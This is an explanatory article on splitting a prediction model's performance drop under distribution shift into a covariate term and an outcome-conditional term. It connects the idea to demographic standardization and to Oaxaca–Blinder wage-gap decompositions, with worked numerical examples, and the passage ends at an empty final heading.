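# Decomposing Real Distribution Shifts into Covariate Shift and Outcome-Conditional Shift

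## The performance drop and the two changes that can cause it

A prediction model is a rule, fitted to past cases, that uses the recorded facts about a new case to guess something unknown about it, such as whether a patient has an infection or whether a borrower will repay. People routinely apply these rules to a population other than the one they were fitted to, such as another state or a later year, and the rules often do worse there. Researchers call the difference between the two populations a distribution shift. It has two basic forms. The new population may contain a different mix of cases, or the outcome may relate differently to the same recorded facts. Both can happen at once, so we can't tell from a drop in accuracy alone how much each contributed. Decomposition methods try to estimate each contribution.

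Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give a small example from US census records. They trained a model on people in West Virginia to predict from demographic information whether a person has a job, then applied it to people in Maryland. It was right about 70% of the West Virginians and 61% of the Marylanders. Both figures come from people outside the training sample, so overfitting doesn't explain the gap. Maryland may have more people whose employment is hard to predict in any state, or people with identical records may have different chances of having a job in the two states. Cai and colleagues knew the cause because they had created it by leaving education out of the records, but an analyst who sees such a drop in practice doesn't know the cause in advance.

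### Definitions

The source, P, is the population that supplied the training cases, and the target, Q, is the population people apply the model to. The covariates, X, are the recorded features the model uses to predict the outcome, Y. In the census case, P is West Virginia, Q is Maryland, X includes a person's age, and Y is whether the person is employed.

A loss is a number that scores one prediction against what actually happened. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which makes the average loss the same thing as the error rate: 30% in West Virginia and 39% in Maryland. The conditional loss is the average loss among cases that share the same covariates. In the source it is

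R_P(x) = E_P[loss | X = x],

where E_P means the average over the source, and R_Q(x) is the corresponding average in the target. If x stands for married women aged 40, then R_P(x) is the model's error rate among such women in West Virginia and R_Q(x) its error rate among such women in Maryland. The model makes the same prediction for all of them, since their recorded features are identical. Any difference between the two rates must therefore come from a difference in how many of these women have jobs.

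Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of X between source and target. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a model fitted to younger patients and then used on an older population. Outcome-conditional shift is a change in the distribution of Y given X. Their example is a revised treatment protocol, after which patients with the same features have different outcomes. Papers also call this Y|X shift or concept shift, and those on data that arrive over time usually call covariate shift "virtual drift" and outcome-conditional shift "real drift". Many authors, among them Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, reserve "covariate shift" for cases in which X changes and Y given X does not. The looser sense defined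 above is more useful for decomposition, because both distributions may have changed. Butler and colleagues judge that such mixed shifts are more common than not in healthcare.

Label shift is a change in the distribution of Y while the distribution of X given Y stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, which makes the disease more common without changing its symptoms. Label shift can change both the distribution of X and the distribution of Y given X, so it is not a third component separate from those two changes. Suppose the only recorded feature is a cough, which 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of other patients have. If the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 5%, the share who cough rises from about 10% to 14%, and the chance that a patient who coughs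 has pneumonia rises from 0.9% to 32%.

### The two-term identity

Averaging the conditional loss over a population's own covariates gives back that population's total loss. The source loss is therefore E_P[R_P] and the target loss is E_Q[R_Q]. These expressions differ in two places: the covariates over which the average runs, and the conditional loss inside it. An analyst can change them one at a time. Start from E_P[R_P], put in the target's covariates to get E_Q[R_P], then put in the target's conditional loss to get E_Q[R_Q]. Adding and subtracting the middle quantity gives

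E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_Q[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_Q[R_Q − R_P].

The part in round brackets is the covariate term, which keeps the conditional loss as it was in the source and changes the mix of cases. The last part is the outcome term, which keeps the mix of cases as it is in the target and changes the conditional loss. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) states the identity in this form. Because the identity is arithmetic, the two terms add up to the whole drop for any kind of model.

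The middle quantity, E_Q[R_P], is the error rate the model would have among people with Maryland's covariates and West Virginia's relationship between covariates and employment. No such population exists. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, note that analysts have performance figures only for the source and the target, not for a mixture in which just one part has shifted. Analysts therefore have to estimate the model's performance on the mixture.

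The standard way to compute E_Q[R_P] is to reweight the source cases. Each case gets weight q(x)/p(x), where q(x) and p(x) are how common its covariates are in the target and the source, and the weighted average loss equals E_Q[R_P]. Lipton and colleagues trace the use of such weights for correcting models to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. If Maryland has a kind of person whom West Virginia lacks, then R_P is undefined for that person, and so E_Q[R_P] is undefined too.

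### A two-group example

Suppose that the only covariate is whether a person is young or old, and that the model has these error rates:

| Group | Share of source | Share of target | Error rate in source | Error rate in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 40% | 10% | 15% |
| Old | 20% | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 14% | 33% |

The overall error rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14% on the source and 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 45 = 33% on the target, a difference of 19 points. The middle quantity combines the target's shares with the source's error rates, which gives 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22%. So the covariate term is 22 − 14 = 8 points and the outcome term is 33 − 22 = 11 points. Reweighting the source cases also gives 22%, with each young case counted 40/80 = 0.5 times and each old case 60/20 = 3 times.

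Nothing in the arithmetic obliges the covariates to go first, and replacing the outcomes first divides the same 19 points differently.

The example also shows that the two terms require different data. To get the 22%, an analyst needs outcomes from the source but only ages from the target. That is convenient because, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) observe in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, outcomes are often absent or late once a model is in use, and teams commonly monitor the input data instead. But an analyst who had only ages from the target might well forecast 22%, when the true figure would be 33%. The missing 11 points are the outcome term, which more data on ages would not have revealed.

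Either term can also be negative. If the error rates stay as in the table but the target is 95% young, total error rises only from 14% to 16.5%, even though the error rate in each group is 1.5 times what it was in the source. The outcome term is 5.5 points, but a covariate term of −3 points offsets more than half of it, because the young group, which has the lower error rate, makes up more of the target than of the source.

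### Why the split matters

The two changes usually call for different repairs. If the mix of cases has changed, the old data may still contain enough information to train a better model. Cai and colleagues tested this with a census sample in which people up to the age of 25 were overrepresented. The resulting model reached 69% accuracy in the general population. Refitting it to the same records, reweighted to resemble that population, raised accuracy to 80%. Reweighting can't make up for cases that are missing from the sample, however. When the training sample had nobody over 25, they instead collected data from all ages, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

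Even when only the covariate distribution has changed, reweighting doesn't always help. If the family of models contains the true relationship between X and Y, unweighted fitting will find it given enough source cases, so weights aren't necessary. They are needed when the family is too simple to contain it. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve will follow the curve where the source cases are dense, and weights shift the fit toward the region where the target cases lie. Older results had established this need for weights for models with a fixed, small number of parameters. Gogolashvili and colleagues proved that it also holds for kernel ridge regression, a much more flexible class, whenever the true relationship lies outside what the model can represent.

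Outcome-conditional shift is harder to repair from old data, because reweighting changes how much an old case counts but not its outcome. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), the main difficulty is that the source data may offer little insight into the target. The usual remedies are to collect new outcome data from the target and fit a new model, or to add features that account for the difference. In the Maryland case, Cai and colleagues added education as a feature to the West Virginia records and refitted the model, and accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

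Sometimes neither of these repairs is the right one. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The input data look different there, so investigators reweight, but performance barely improves. They then learn that the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which would give different readings for the same patient. The relationship between recorded vital signs and sepsis has changed, and the right repair is to calibrate the instruments.

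The same reasoning applies to estimates other than model error. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) applies it to market research in which a language model simulates consumers. Reweighting the simulated panel can correct the forecast if the panel has too many young urban shoppers, but not if those simulated shoppers are keener to buy than real ones. Correcting that second error requires answers from real people.

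### A shift and its effect on a model's loss

Both terms are in units of one model's loss, so they measure how a shift affected that model, not how large the shift was. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, focus on the distinction between harmful and benign shifts and give an example of a large benign one. Two classes of cases form well-separated clouds, and the share of the first class falls from 70% to 30%. A model that separates the clouds in the source will also separate them in the target. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, point out that for recent pretrained models of tabular data, monitors that compare only the inputs are sensitive to shifts of this kind, which need not degrade performance.

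Outcome-conditional shift can also be harmless or even helpful. Suppose a model predicts "employed" for everyone in a group whose employment rate is 70% in the source and 90% in the target. The relationship between X and Y has changed substantially, but the model's error rate in the group has dropped from 30% to 10%. Gains and losses can also cancel. Suppose the model predicts "employed" for everyone in two groups that are the same size in the target. Employment rises from 70% in the source to 80% in the target in the first group, and falls from 80% to 70% in the second. The average error is 25% under either relationship, so the outcome term is zero even though the relationship changed in both groups. An outcome term near zero is therefore good evidence that any change in Y given X didn't worsen this model's average performance, but weak evidence that Y given X stayed the same.

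A rise in loss also doesn't prove that a better model is available. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet et al., 2022) shows that the loss of a fixed model can change while the best possible model stays the same, and that the reverse can happen too. For example, if older people's employment is harder to predict from the census features, any model, including the best one, will make more errors on a target with more older people. The covariate term will correctly be positive, but refitting the model won't reduce the loss.

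The question of which term is larger is interesting largely because of an idea from causal inference. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) states that the distribution of an outcome given all of its direct causes stays the same under interventions on other variables, provided that nothing intervenes on the outcome itself. A model that uses every direct cause should therefore have an outcome term of about zero in a new population that differs only by such interventions. This can fail if a cause is missing, and decompositions can help test whether it holds in real data.

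## Wage-gap decompositions in labor economics

Demographers and labor economists were splitting differences in death rates and wages between populations this way decades before machine-learning researchers did the same for differences in loss. Suppose men earn more than women on average. The men may have more experience, which employers reward in everyone, or employers may pay men more than women with the same experience. The problem has the same form as the West Virginia and Maryland example, with experience as the covariate and pay as the outcome.

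### Rates within cells

A town with many old people will have many deaths even if everyone there is healthy for their age. Demographers dealt with this by standardization: they took each group's death rates by age, sex and race, applied them to one standard population, and compared the results. That removes the effect of composition from the comparison, but it doesn't measure how large the effect was. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a professor of sociology and demography at the University of Chicago, published a formula that measures both parts. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set it out for a single covariate that sorts people into cells, such as age groups:

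rate in A − rate in B = Σ (s_A − s_B) × (r_A + r_B)/2 + Σ (r_A − r_B) × (s_A + s_B)/2.

The sums run over the cells, s is the share of a group's members in a cell, and r is the rate in that cell. The first sum is the part due to composition and the second is the part due to the rates themselves. Here is an invented case with two towns:

| Age | Share of town A | Share of town B | Deaths per 1,000 in A | Deaths per 1,000 in B |
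|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 70% | 90% | 2 | 4 |
| 65 and over | 30% | 10% | 40 | 50 |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 13.4 | 8.6 |

Town A has 4.8 more deaths per 1,000 people than town B, although its death rate is lower in both age groups. The difference in age composition contributes 0.2 × 45 − 0.2 × 3 = 8.4 deaths, and the difference in death rates contributes −(0.8 × 2) − (0.2 × 10) = −3.6. These calculations use averages of the two towns' figures, and using one town's figures alone would give somewhat different contributions.

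The formula needs only shares and rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that this helps when privacy concerns keep individual records closed.

Kitagawa also gave a three-part version, with a separate interaction term for the part that arises because shares and rates both differ. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, applied it to 9.4 million US job postings from 2021 to mid-2025. They scored each posting's exposure, meaning how far generative AI could perform or speed up its tasks, and grouped the postings into kinds of job by occupation, industry and seniority. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, a shift in hiring toward less exposed kinds of job accounted for 52% of the decline in average exposure. Changes in tasks within the same kind of job accounted for 39.5%, and the interaction for the remaining 8.5%.

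A covariate can predict an outcome very well and still contribute nothing to a gap. The Census Bureau's manual *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives the example of race and poverty in the United States. Race would probably help a great deal in predicting whether a person is poor, but if the country's racial composition hardly changes between two years, it can't explain much of the change in the poverty rate.

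Grouping workers into cells by their covariate values leaves too few people in each cell when there are many covariates. Ten covariates with five values each make almost ten million cells, most of which would be empty in any survey.

### One regression per group

Two economists got around this in 1973 with linear regression. Oaxaca (1973) used it in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets* to estimate how much discrimination women workers faced in the United States, and Alan Blinder published nearly the same method that year. According to Oaxaca and Sierminska, neither cited Kitagawa because researchers in the two fields read little of each other's work at the time. Economists call the method the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, and some recent papers add Kitagawa's name.

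The analyst fits one regression to the men and another to the women. Each has an intercept, a, and a coefficient, b, for every covariate, and together they describe how that group's pay depends on its recorded characteristics. A least-squares line with an intercept always passes through the group's averages, so each group's mean wage equals a + b × (mean covariate) exactly. Subtracting one equation from the other and rearranging gives

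mean wage of men − mean wage of women = (x̄_M − x̄_W) b_M + [x̄_W (b_M − b_W) + (a_M − a_W)],

where x̄ is a group's mean covariate. With several covariates, each product becomes a sum over them.

Suppose years of experience is the only covariate. Men average 20 years and earn $12 an hour plus $0.50 for each year, while women average 10 years and earn $11 plus $0.40 for each year. The mean wages are then $22 and $15, a gap of $7. Women with their actual experience would average $17 on the men's pay schedule, so the difference in experience accounts for $5 of the gap (10 × $0.50). The remaining $2 is the difference in pay for the same experience, with $1 from the lower reward per year (10 × $0.10) and $1 from the lower starting wage. This calculation uses men as the reference group, meaning that their pay schedule stays fixed while experience changes. Using women as the reference would change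 both the $5 and the $2.

Economists call the $5 the "explained" part and the $2 the "unexplained" part. These are older names for the covariate term and the outcome term defined in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026). "Explained" means only that the recorded covariates account for that much of the gap, given how pay varies with them in the reference group. It doesn't mean that experience causes higher pay, or that anyone knows why men have more experience.

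Kitagawa's method is a special case of the regression method. If the outcome is binary and the covariates are sets of categories with one indicator for each, the coefficients of a linear regression are the rates in the cells. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that the two decompositions then agree exactly, if both use the same reference.

Regression can handle many covariates at once, but it requires assuming that pay changes along a straight line. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, consider that assumption likely to be inadequate for the relationships that arise in practice. When it fails, the decomposition can report an unexplained part where none exists. Suppose that employers pay men and women on the same schedule, which starts at $10, rises by $1 a year for ten years, and then stays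 at $20. If the women are spread evenly between 0 and 10 years of experience and the men between 10 and 20, the women average $15 and the men $20. A line fitted to the men's wages is flat, so its coefficient is zero and the formula assigns none of the $5 gap to experience. The whole gap is counted as unexplained, although two workers with the same experience would always earn the same. The regression gives no sign of this error, because the line can be extended to levels of experience that no man in the data has.

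### Reweighting to get a whole distribution

The regression formula also decomposes only averages, and by the 1990s economists wanted to explain why American wages had become more unequal. A decomposition of average pay can miss causes such as the minimum wage, which affects low earners but may barely change the average. *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992* (DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux, 1996) therefore decomposes the whole distribution of wages, by estimating what it would have been in 1988 if workers' attributes had stayed as they were in 1979.

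They illustrated the idea with unions. Among men with 12 years of education and 10 to 30 years of experience, 47% belonged to unions in 1979 and 35% in 1988. Counting each union member in the 1988 sample 0.47/0.35 = 1.34 times and each non-member 0.53/0.65 = 0.82 times restores the 1979 membership rate while keeping 1988 wages. A smoothed histogram of the weighted wages is the counterfactual distribution. It lies mostly to the right of the actual 1988 distribution, so these men would generally have earned more had membership not fallen, although the difference shrinks among the best paid.

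With many attributes, the analyst would need to know how common each combination was in each year, which is the problem of empty cells again. DiNardo and colleagues avoided it with Bayes' rule, which turns the ratio of the two frequencies into

weight(x) = [Pr(1979 | x) / Pr(1988 | x)] × [Pr(1988) / Pr(1979)].

When the two samples are pooled, Pr(1979 | x) is the probability that a worker with attributes x comes from 1979, which economists call a propensity score, and Pr(1979) is the share of the pool that comes from 1979. If the two samples are equally large and a certain kind of worker comes from 1979 with probability 0.6, each such worker in the 1988 sample gets a weight of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Predicting a single yes-or-no variable, the worker's year, is routine and much easier than describing the joint distribution of twenty or thirty attributes. DiNardo and colleagues predicted the year with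 a probit model, a standard regression for yes-or-no variables. The procedure does not assume that wages depend linearly on attributes, but the accuracy of the weights depends on how well the model estimates the probability of each year.

Their data came from the Current Population Survey, the US government's regular household survey, with about 150,000 workers a year. They measured inequality mainly by the standard deviation of log wages, which rose by 0.072 for men and 0.090 for women between 1979 and 1988. They divided the rise as follows:

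| Factor | Share of the rise, men | Share of the rise, women |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the real minimum wage | 24.8% | 30.2% |
| Decline of unions | 14.3% | 3.2% |
| Other worker attributes | 14.3% | 25.9% |
| Supply and demand for kinds of worker | 22.3% | 19.3% |
| Unexplained | 24.4% | 21.2% |

Only two of these rows, unions and other attributes (such as education, experience, occupation and industry), come from reweighting the workforce. The minimum wage isn't an attribute of a worker, so to restore it to its 1979 level, DiNardo and colleagues replaced the part of the 1988 wage distribution at or below the 1979 minimum with the corresponding part of the 1979 distribution, adjusted for the change in the workforce. They assumed that the minimum affects neither employment nor wages above it, and argued that dropping either assumption would increase its estimated effect.

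In the terms used for model performance, unions and other attributes belong to the covariate term, which accounts for about 29% of the rise for each sex. The other 71% belongs to the outcome term because it comes from changes in what workers with given attributes earned. The minimum wage and supply and demand together account for about two thirds of that 71%. A two-part decomposition of the same data would have labeled the entire 71% "unexplained".

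These percentages depend on how the decomposition is done. Taking the factors in reverse order raises the unions' share for men from 14% to 21%, although unions and the minimum wage together still account for about 38%. The choice of statistic matters more. Worker attributes explain 62% of the rise in men's inequality by the Theil coefficient, which emphasizes the extremes of the distribution, but only 8% by the Gini coefficient, which gives more weight to the middle. The results also vary across the wage distribution. The minimum wage accounts for 66% of the growth in the gap between men at the 10th percentile and men at the median, but none of the growth between the median and the 90th percentile, a difference that a decomposition of average wages would not show.

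DiNardo and colleagues concede that it is "a misuse of language" to call their counterfactual the distribution that would have prevailed with 1979 attributes. The counterfactual combines workers' 1979 attributes with the 1988 pay schedule. In a real economy the schedule would have responded, because employers would probably have had to pay graduates more if there were fewer of them. DiNardo and colleagues also think they probably overstate the effect of unions, because union members may differ from other workers in ways that the survey doesn't record.

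Sampling error is another problem, because the weights and the wages are both estimates. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Melly (2013) studied inference for counterfactual distributions, that is, how far an estimated distribution could differ from the true one by chance.

### Why the unexplained part does not measure discrimination

Oaxaca devised the method to measure discrimination, and many economists have read the unexplained part that way. Madden, in *Towards a Broader Explanation of Male-Female Wage Differences*, remarks that the part due to different returns is "usually called discrimination". The reading has a basis in theory. In a chapter that builds on the 1973 article, Oaxaca writes the pay gap as

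ln(G + 1) = ln(D + 1) + ln(productivity of men / productivity of women),

where G is the proportional gap in pay and D is the extent of discrimination. If men and women are equally productive, the whole gap is discrimination. If they aren't, discrimination is what remains after subtracting the difference in productivity.

Surveys, however, record education, experience and perhaps occupation rather than productivity, and the unexplained part is the gap that remains after subtracting the effects of these covariates. It equals the gap that would remain after accounting for productivity only if the covariates capture every difference in productivity and are themselves unaffected by discrimination, and neither is likely to hold.

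Omitting a qualification from the regressions can inflate the unexplained part of the gap. In the earlier example, $2 of the $7 gap was unexplained. Suppose that a licence the survey didn't ask about adds $2 an hour to anyone's pay, and that 70% of men and 20% of women hold it at every level of experience. The licence then raises men's average pay by $1.40 and women's by $0.40, which accounts for the entire $1 difference between their starting wages. Once the analyst adds it to the regressions, the explained part rises to $6 and the unexplained part falls to $1, although nobody's pay has changed. If a larger share of women than men had held the licence, omitting it would instead have hidden some of the unequal pay.

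Including covariates that themselves result from discrimination shrinks the unexplained part of the gap. Suppose women average 10 years of experience but would have averaged 14 if employers had not turned them away in the past. Then 4 × $0.50 = $2 of the "explained" $5 results from discrimination. Similarly, if a firm promotes men ahead of equally able women but pays everyone in a job grade the same, a regression that includes grade will explain the whole gap, even though unfair promotions caused it.

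Fixing one of these problems can worsen the other. Adding covariates is the natural way to account for omitted qualifications, but the covariates that explain most about pay, such as occupation and rank, are also the ones employers influence most. Someone who regards occupation as a free choice will want to include it in the regression, while someone who thinks employers steer women away from certain jobs will want to leave it out. The data can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what ought to count as a fair reason for a difference in pay. In *The challenge of measuring labor market discrimination against women*, Oaxaca similarly asks whether people can agree on which qualifications are relevant. He adds that some unequal treatment of men and women is legal and socially acceptable, so even a perfect measure of unequal treatment wouldn't measure what people object to.

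The unexplained part can therefore serve as an upper or a lower bound on discrimination only if the analyst can argue that one of the two errors is small. If the regressions fit well, it does show that men and women with similar records earn different amounts. Finding out why requires evidence from outside the decomposition, such as how a firm decides on promotions.

### From wages to a model's losses

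These methods can be applied to a prediction model by replacing the two groups of workers with the source and target populations, and each worker's wage with the model's loss on each case. The average wage of workers with given covariates becomes the conditional loss. DiNardo and colleagues' weights carry over unchanged. Their probit model, which predicts the year a worker comes from, becomes a domain classifier, which predicts from the covariates whether a case comes from the source or the target. In the earlier example with young and old people, samples of equal size from the two populations would contain 80 young people from the source for every 40 from the target. The classifier would give a young person a one-third chance of coming from the target, so the weight would be (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5, as before.

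The linear formula works poorly for decomposing losses because it uses only the averages of the covariates, and a loss usually depends on much more than that. For example, if a model is accurate for people near 40 and poor for everyone else, it would perform much worse after moving from a population in which everyone is 40 to one in which half are 20 and half are 60. The linear formula would still give a covariate term of zero, because the average age is the same. Analysts who decompose losses therefore need weights or a flexible model of the conditional loss.

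A loss also differs from a wage because it measures the distance between an outcome and a prediction, not the outcome itself. Koh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, distinguishes the two problems. Koh fits a separate, possibly nonlinear, model to each group and splits the difference in average outcomes, such as the difference in body mass index between British and American men. Splitting a performance drop instead involves one fixed model whose errors differ between populations, and the two analyses can give different results on the same data. Suppose a model predicts "employed" for one group and "not employed" for another group of equal size. The employment rate falls from 90% to 70% in the first group and rises from 10% to 30% in the second. Average employment stays at 50%, so an Oaxaca-style decomposition has no overall difference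 to explain. However, the model's error rate triples from 10% to 30%, and all of the increase belongs to the outcome term.

A worker's wage doesn't depend on whether an economist has used it in a regression, but a model's loss is usually lower on the cases it was trained on. The source losses therefore have to come from cases the model hasn't seen. If an analyst computes them on training cases, R_P will be too low. When it is too low by about the same amount everywhere, the covariate term stays correct and the whole error goes into the outcome term, so ordinary overfitting looks like a change in the relationship between X and Y.

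As in the dispute about discrimination, a covariate missing from the records can distort the decomposition. It can inflate the outcome term, just as the missing licence inflated the unexplained part of the wage gap. Leaving education out of the census records had this effect in Maryland. Covariates that result from unfair treatment are mostly not a concern here, because the aim is to explain why predictions got worse, not to judge whether anyone deserved their wage. If job grade predicts pay equally well in both populations, it can account for a change in the model's errors regardless of how people got their grades.

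## How the order of replacement changes the answer

In the example with young and old people, the model's error rate was 14% on the source and 33% on the target. Replacing the covariates first gave a covariate term of 8 points and an outcome term of 11, which made the change in error rates within each age group look like the larger cause. An analyst could equally well replace those error rates first. The source's ages combined with the target's error rates give 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 45 = 21%, so the outcome term is 21 − 14 = 7 points and the covariate term is 33 − 21 = 12. This order makes the change in ages look like the larger cause, although the data are the same.

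Banks face this problem when they explain why a credit loss forecast changed from one run to the next. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes the usual procedure, called walk analysis. The analyst swaps in the new inputs (such as this year's loans, the new economic scenario and the updated models) one at a time and reruns the forecast after each swap. The change at each step counts as the contribution of the input just swapped. Each input's contribution generally depends on the order of the swaps. The contributions add up to the total change in every order, so an exact sum is not evidence that the analyst used the right one.

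### The interaction term

Both versions of the outcome term average the same quantity, R_Q(x) − R_P(x), which is the change in the model's error rate among people with covariates x. It is 5 points for the young and 15 for the old. The two versions differ only in whose ages supply the weights:

covariates first: Σ q(x) × (R_Q(x) − R_P(x)) = 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 15 = 11

outcomes first: Σ p(x) × (R_Q(x) − R_P(x)) = 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7.

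Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction term:

Σ (q(x) − p(x)) × (R_Q(x) − R_P(x)) = −0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 4.

The interaction is positive here because the target has more old people and the error rate rose more among the old. If the error rate had risen by the same number of points in both age groups, the interaction would be zero and the order wouldn't matter.

On its own, the change in ages would have added 8 points to the source's error rate, and the change in error rates would have added 7. The 4 points of interaction are added to whichever change comes second. The order therefore determines which change has the larger effect whenever the interaction is bigger than the difference between the two separate effects, here 1 point.

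The interaction also depends on whether changes are measured as differences or as ratios. In this example the error rate rose by half in both age groups, so the two orders give the same ratios. The change in error rates multiplies total error by 1.5 in either order (from 14% to 21%, or from 22% to 33%), and the change in ages multiplies it by about 1.57.

Changing the order can even reverse the sign of a term. Suppose the error rate among the young had instead fallen from 10% to 5%, while the rate among the old still rose from 30% to 45%. Total error would have risen from 14% to 29%. The average change in error rates is +7 points over the target's ages but −1 point over the source's, so analysts who chose different orders would disagree about whether the new relationship made the model worse or slightly better. The outcome term can reverse like this only if the error rate rises for some kinds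 of people and falls for others.

### Choosing a reference group

*The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* (Jann, 2008) notes that Oaxaca called this an "index number problem" in 1973. The name comes from price statistics, where measured inflation depends on whether statisticians price last year's purchases or this year's. *An Application of the Oaxaca-Blinder Decomposition to the Price Deflation Problem* (Aizcorbe and de Haan, 2024) uses the wage method to split changes in average prices into inflation and changes in quality.

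Analysts have several ways of dealing with the problem. For the original example, with its 19-point difference, they give these answers:

| Method | Covariate term | Outcome term | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source as reference (covariates first) | 8 | 11 | none |
| Target as reference (outcomes first) | 12 | 7 | none |
| Separate interaction, starting from the source | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Separate interaction, starting from the target | 12 | 11 | −4 |
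| Average of the two orders | 10 | 9 | none |
| Pooled reference, equal samples | 11.8 | 7.2 | none |

The simplest approach is to choose one reference group and defend the choice. Economists sometimes have grounds for this. Jann explains that men's pay schedule is the natural reference if employers underpay women but pay men what they would pay anyone without discrimination, while women's is the natural reference if employers instead overpay men. Often there is no particular reason to believe either assumption.

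The practical question can settle which reference to use, even though a model's errors have no equivalent of a non-discriminatory wage. Measuring what the change in ages alone would have done to the model requires the source as reference, which gives 8 points. The same order gives 11 points for the error that would disappear if the old relationship returned in the target's present population. A company that wants to know how much it would gain by returning to its old mix of customers, with the relationship as it is now, needs the target as reference, which gives 12 points. The last two questions are both sensible, but their answers add up to 23 points, more than the whole drop, because undoing either change also removes the interaction.

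The economist Tymon Słoczyński treats the choice of order as a choice of which average gap to estimate. He develops a version of the decomposition in which the unexplained part is the average gap across both groups together. This average has a clear meaning, but its value depends on the relative sizes of the groups. In the example, the outcome term would be 9 points with equal samples from source and target, and 7.4 points with nine source cases for every target case.

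Quintero and colleagues doubt that the question being asked always determines which group should be the reference. When they considered two hospitals with different death rates, neither seemed the more natural reference, and they weren't sure that the two directions correspond to different policy questions. They also found no consistent convention in published studies. Some use men as the reference, some use women, and many report only one reference without saying why they leave out the other.

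### Reporting, sharing or pooling the interaction

Analysts who don't want to assign the interaction to either cause can report it as a third term. *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects* (2012) argues for this approach and criticizes methods that replace one factor at a time for treating interactions restrictively. Another advantage, which Giesecke and Jann point out in *Decomposition methods*, is that both main terms then refer to the same group. The 8 and the 7 in the table are both changes to the source, whereas in the usual pair of 8 and 11, the 11 is a change to the target's population.

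Reporting the interaction separately also lets readers see whether the choice of reference matters. Jann decomposed the gap in log wages between 751 men and 683 women in a 1998 Swiss survey. Differences in education, experience and tenure contributed 0.085 of the 0.173 gap, differences in pay for the same characteristics contributed 0.083, and the interaction contributed only 0.006. Because the interaction is so small, the covariates account for about half the gap whichever group is the reference.

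The three terms still depend on the starting point when the interaction is large. The same example gives 12, 11 and −4 when we start from the target, so the interaction changes sign. The earlier year is an obvious starting point for comparing two years, but two hospitals have no such order.

Averaging the two orders gives 10 points for the covariates and 9 for the outcomes. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint payoff among players by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join. As Koh notes, it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, players who contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and each player's share in a combined game is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games. The equal-shares condition gives each cause half of the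 interaction. This split is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the data shows that half of the 4 points belongs to age. Kitagawa's 1955 formula makes the same compromise, since it uses simple averages of both groups' rates and shares, as Oaxaca and Sierminska point out.

Averaging the two orders also requires both hypothetical populations to make sense, whereas a single order requires only one. Mei and Lin warn that some combinations of a bank's inputs are not meaningful, for instance when a manual adjustment is valid only under one economic scenario.

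Averaging the two results can also hide a large disagreement between them. Quintero and colleagues constructed a case with a total gap of 1. With one group as reference, the covariate term is 11 and the outcome term is −10. With the other, they are −9 and 10. The averages are 1 and 0, which would suggest that the covariates account for the whole gap and that differences in how they relate to the outcome contribute nothing.

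A pooled reference combines the source and target samples and estimates one relationship for both. In the example, this means calculating one error rate for all young people and another for all old people. With equal sample sizes, the rates are 11.7% and 41.3%, and the covariate term is 0.4 × (41.3 − 11.7) = 11.8 points. With ten times as many source cases as target cases, the covariate term falls to 9.3 points, although neither population has changed.

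Pooling can also give a wrong answer when both orders give the same one. Suppose the error rate had risen by 10 points in each age group, to 20% and 40%. The interaction is then zero, and both orders give a covariate term of 8 and an outcome term of 10. The pooled reference with equal samples gives 9.7 and 8.3. Most of the old people in the pool come from the target, where errors are more common at every age, so some of the difference between the populations looks like a difference between old and young. Jann derives the same distortion for wages, where a pooled regression in effect explains part of the pay gap between men and women by their sex. *Unexplained gaps and Oaxaca-Blinder decompositions* (Elder, Goddeeris and Haider, 2010) shows that a commonly used pooled method systematically overstates the contribution of the covariates. Jann corrects the distortion by including an indicator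 for group membership in the pooled regression. This restores the correct 8 and 10 when the interaction is zero, but otherwise the answer is still a compromise between the two orders. Cai and colleagues avoid using either population as the reference by comparing error rates over a shared population.

### How often conclusions reverse

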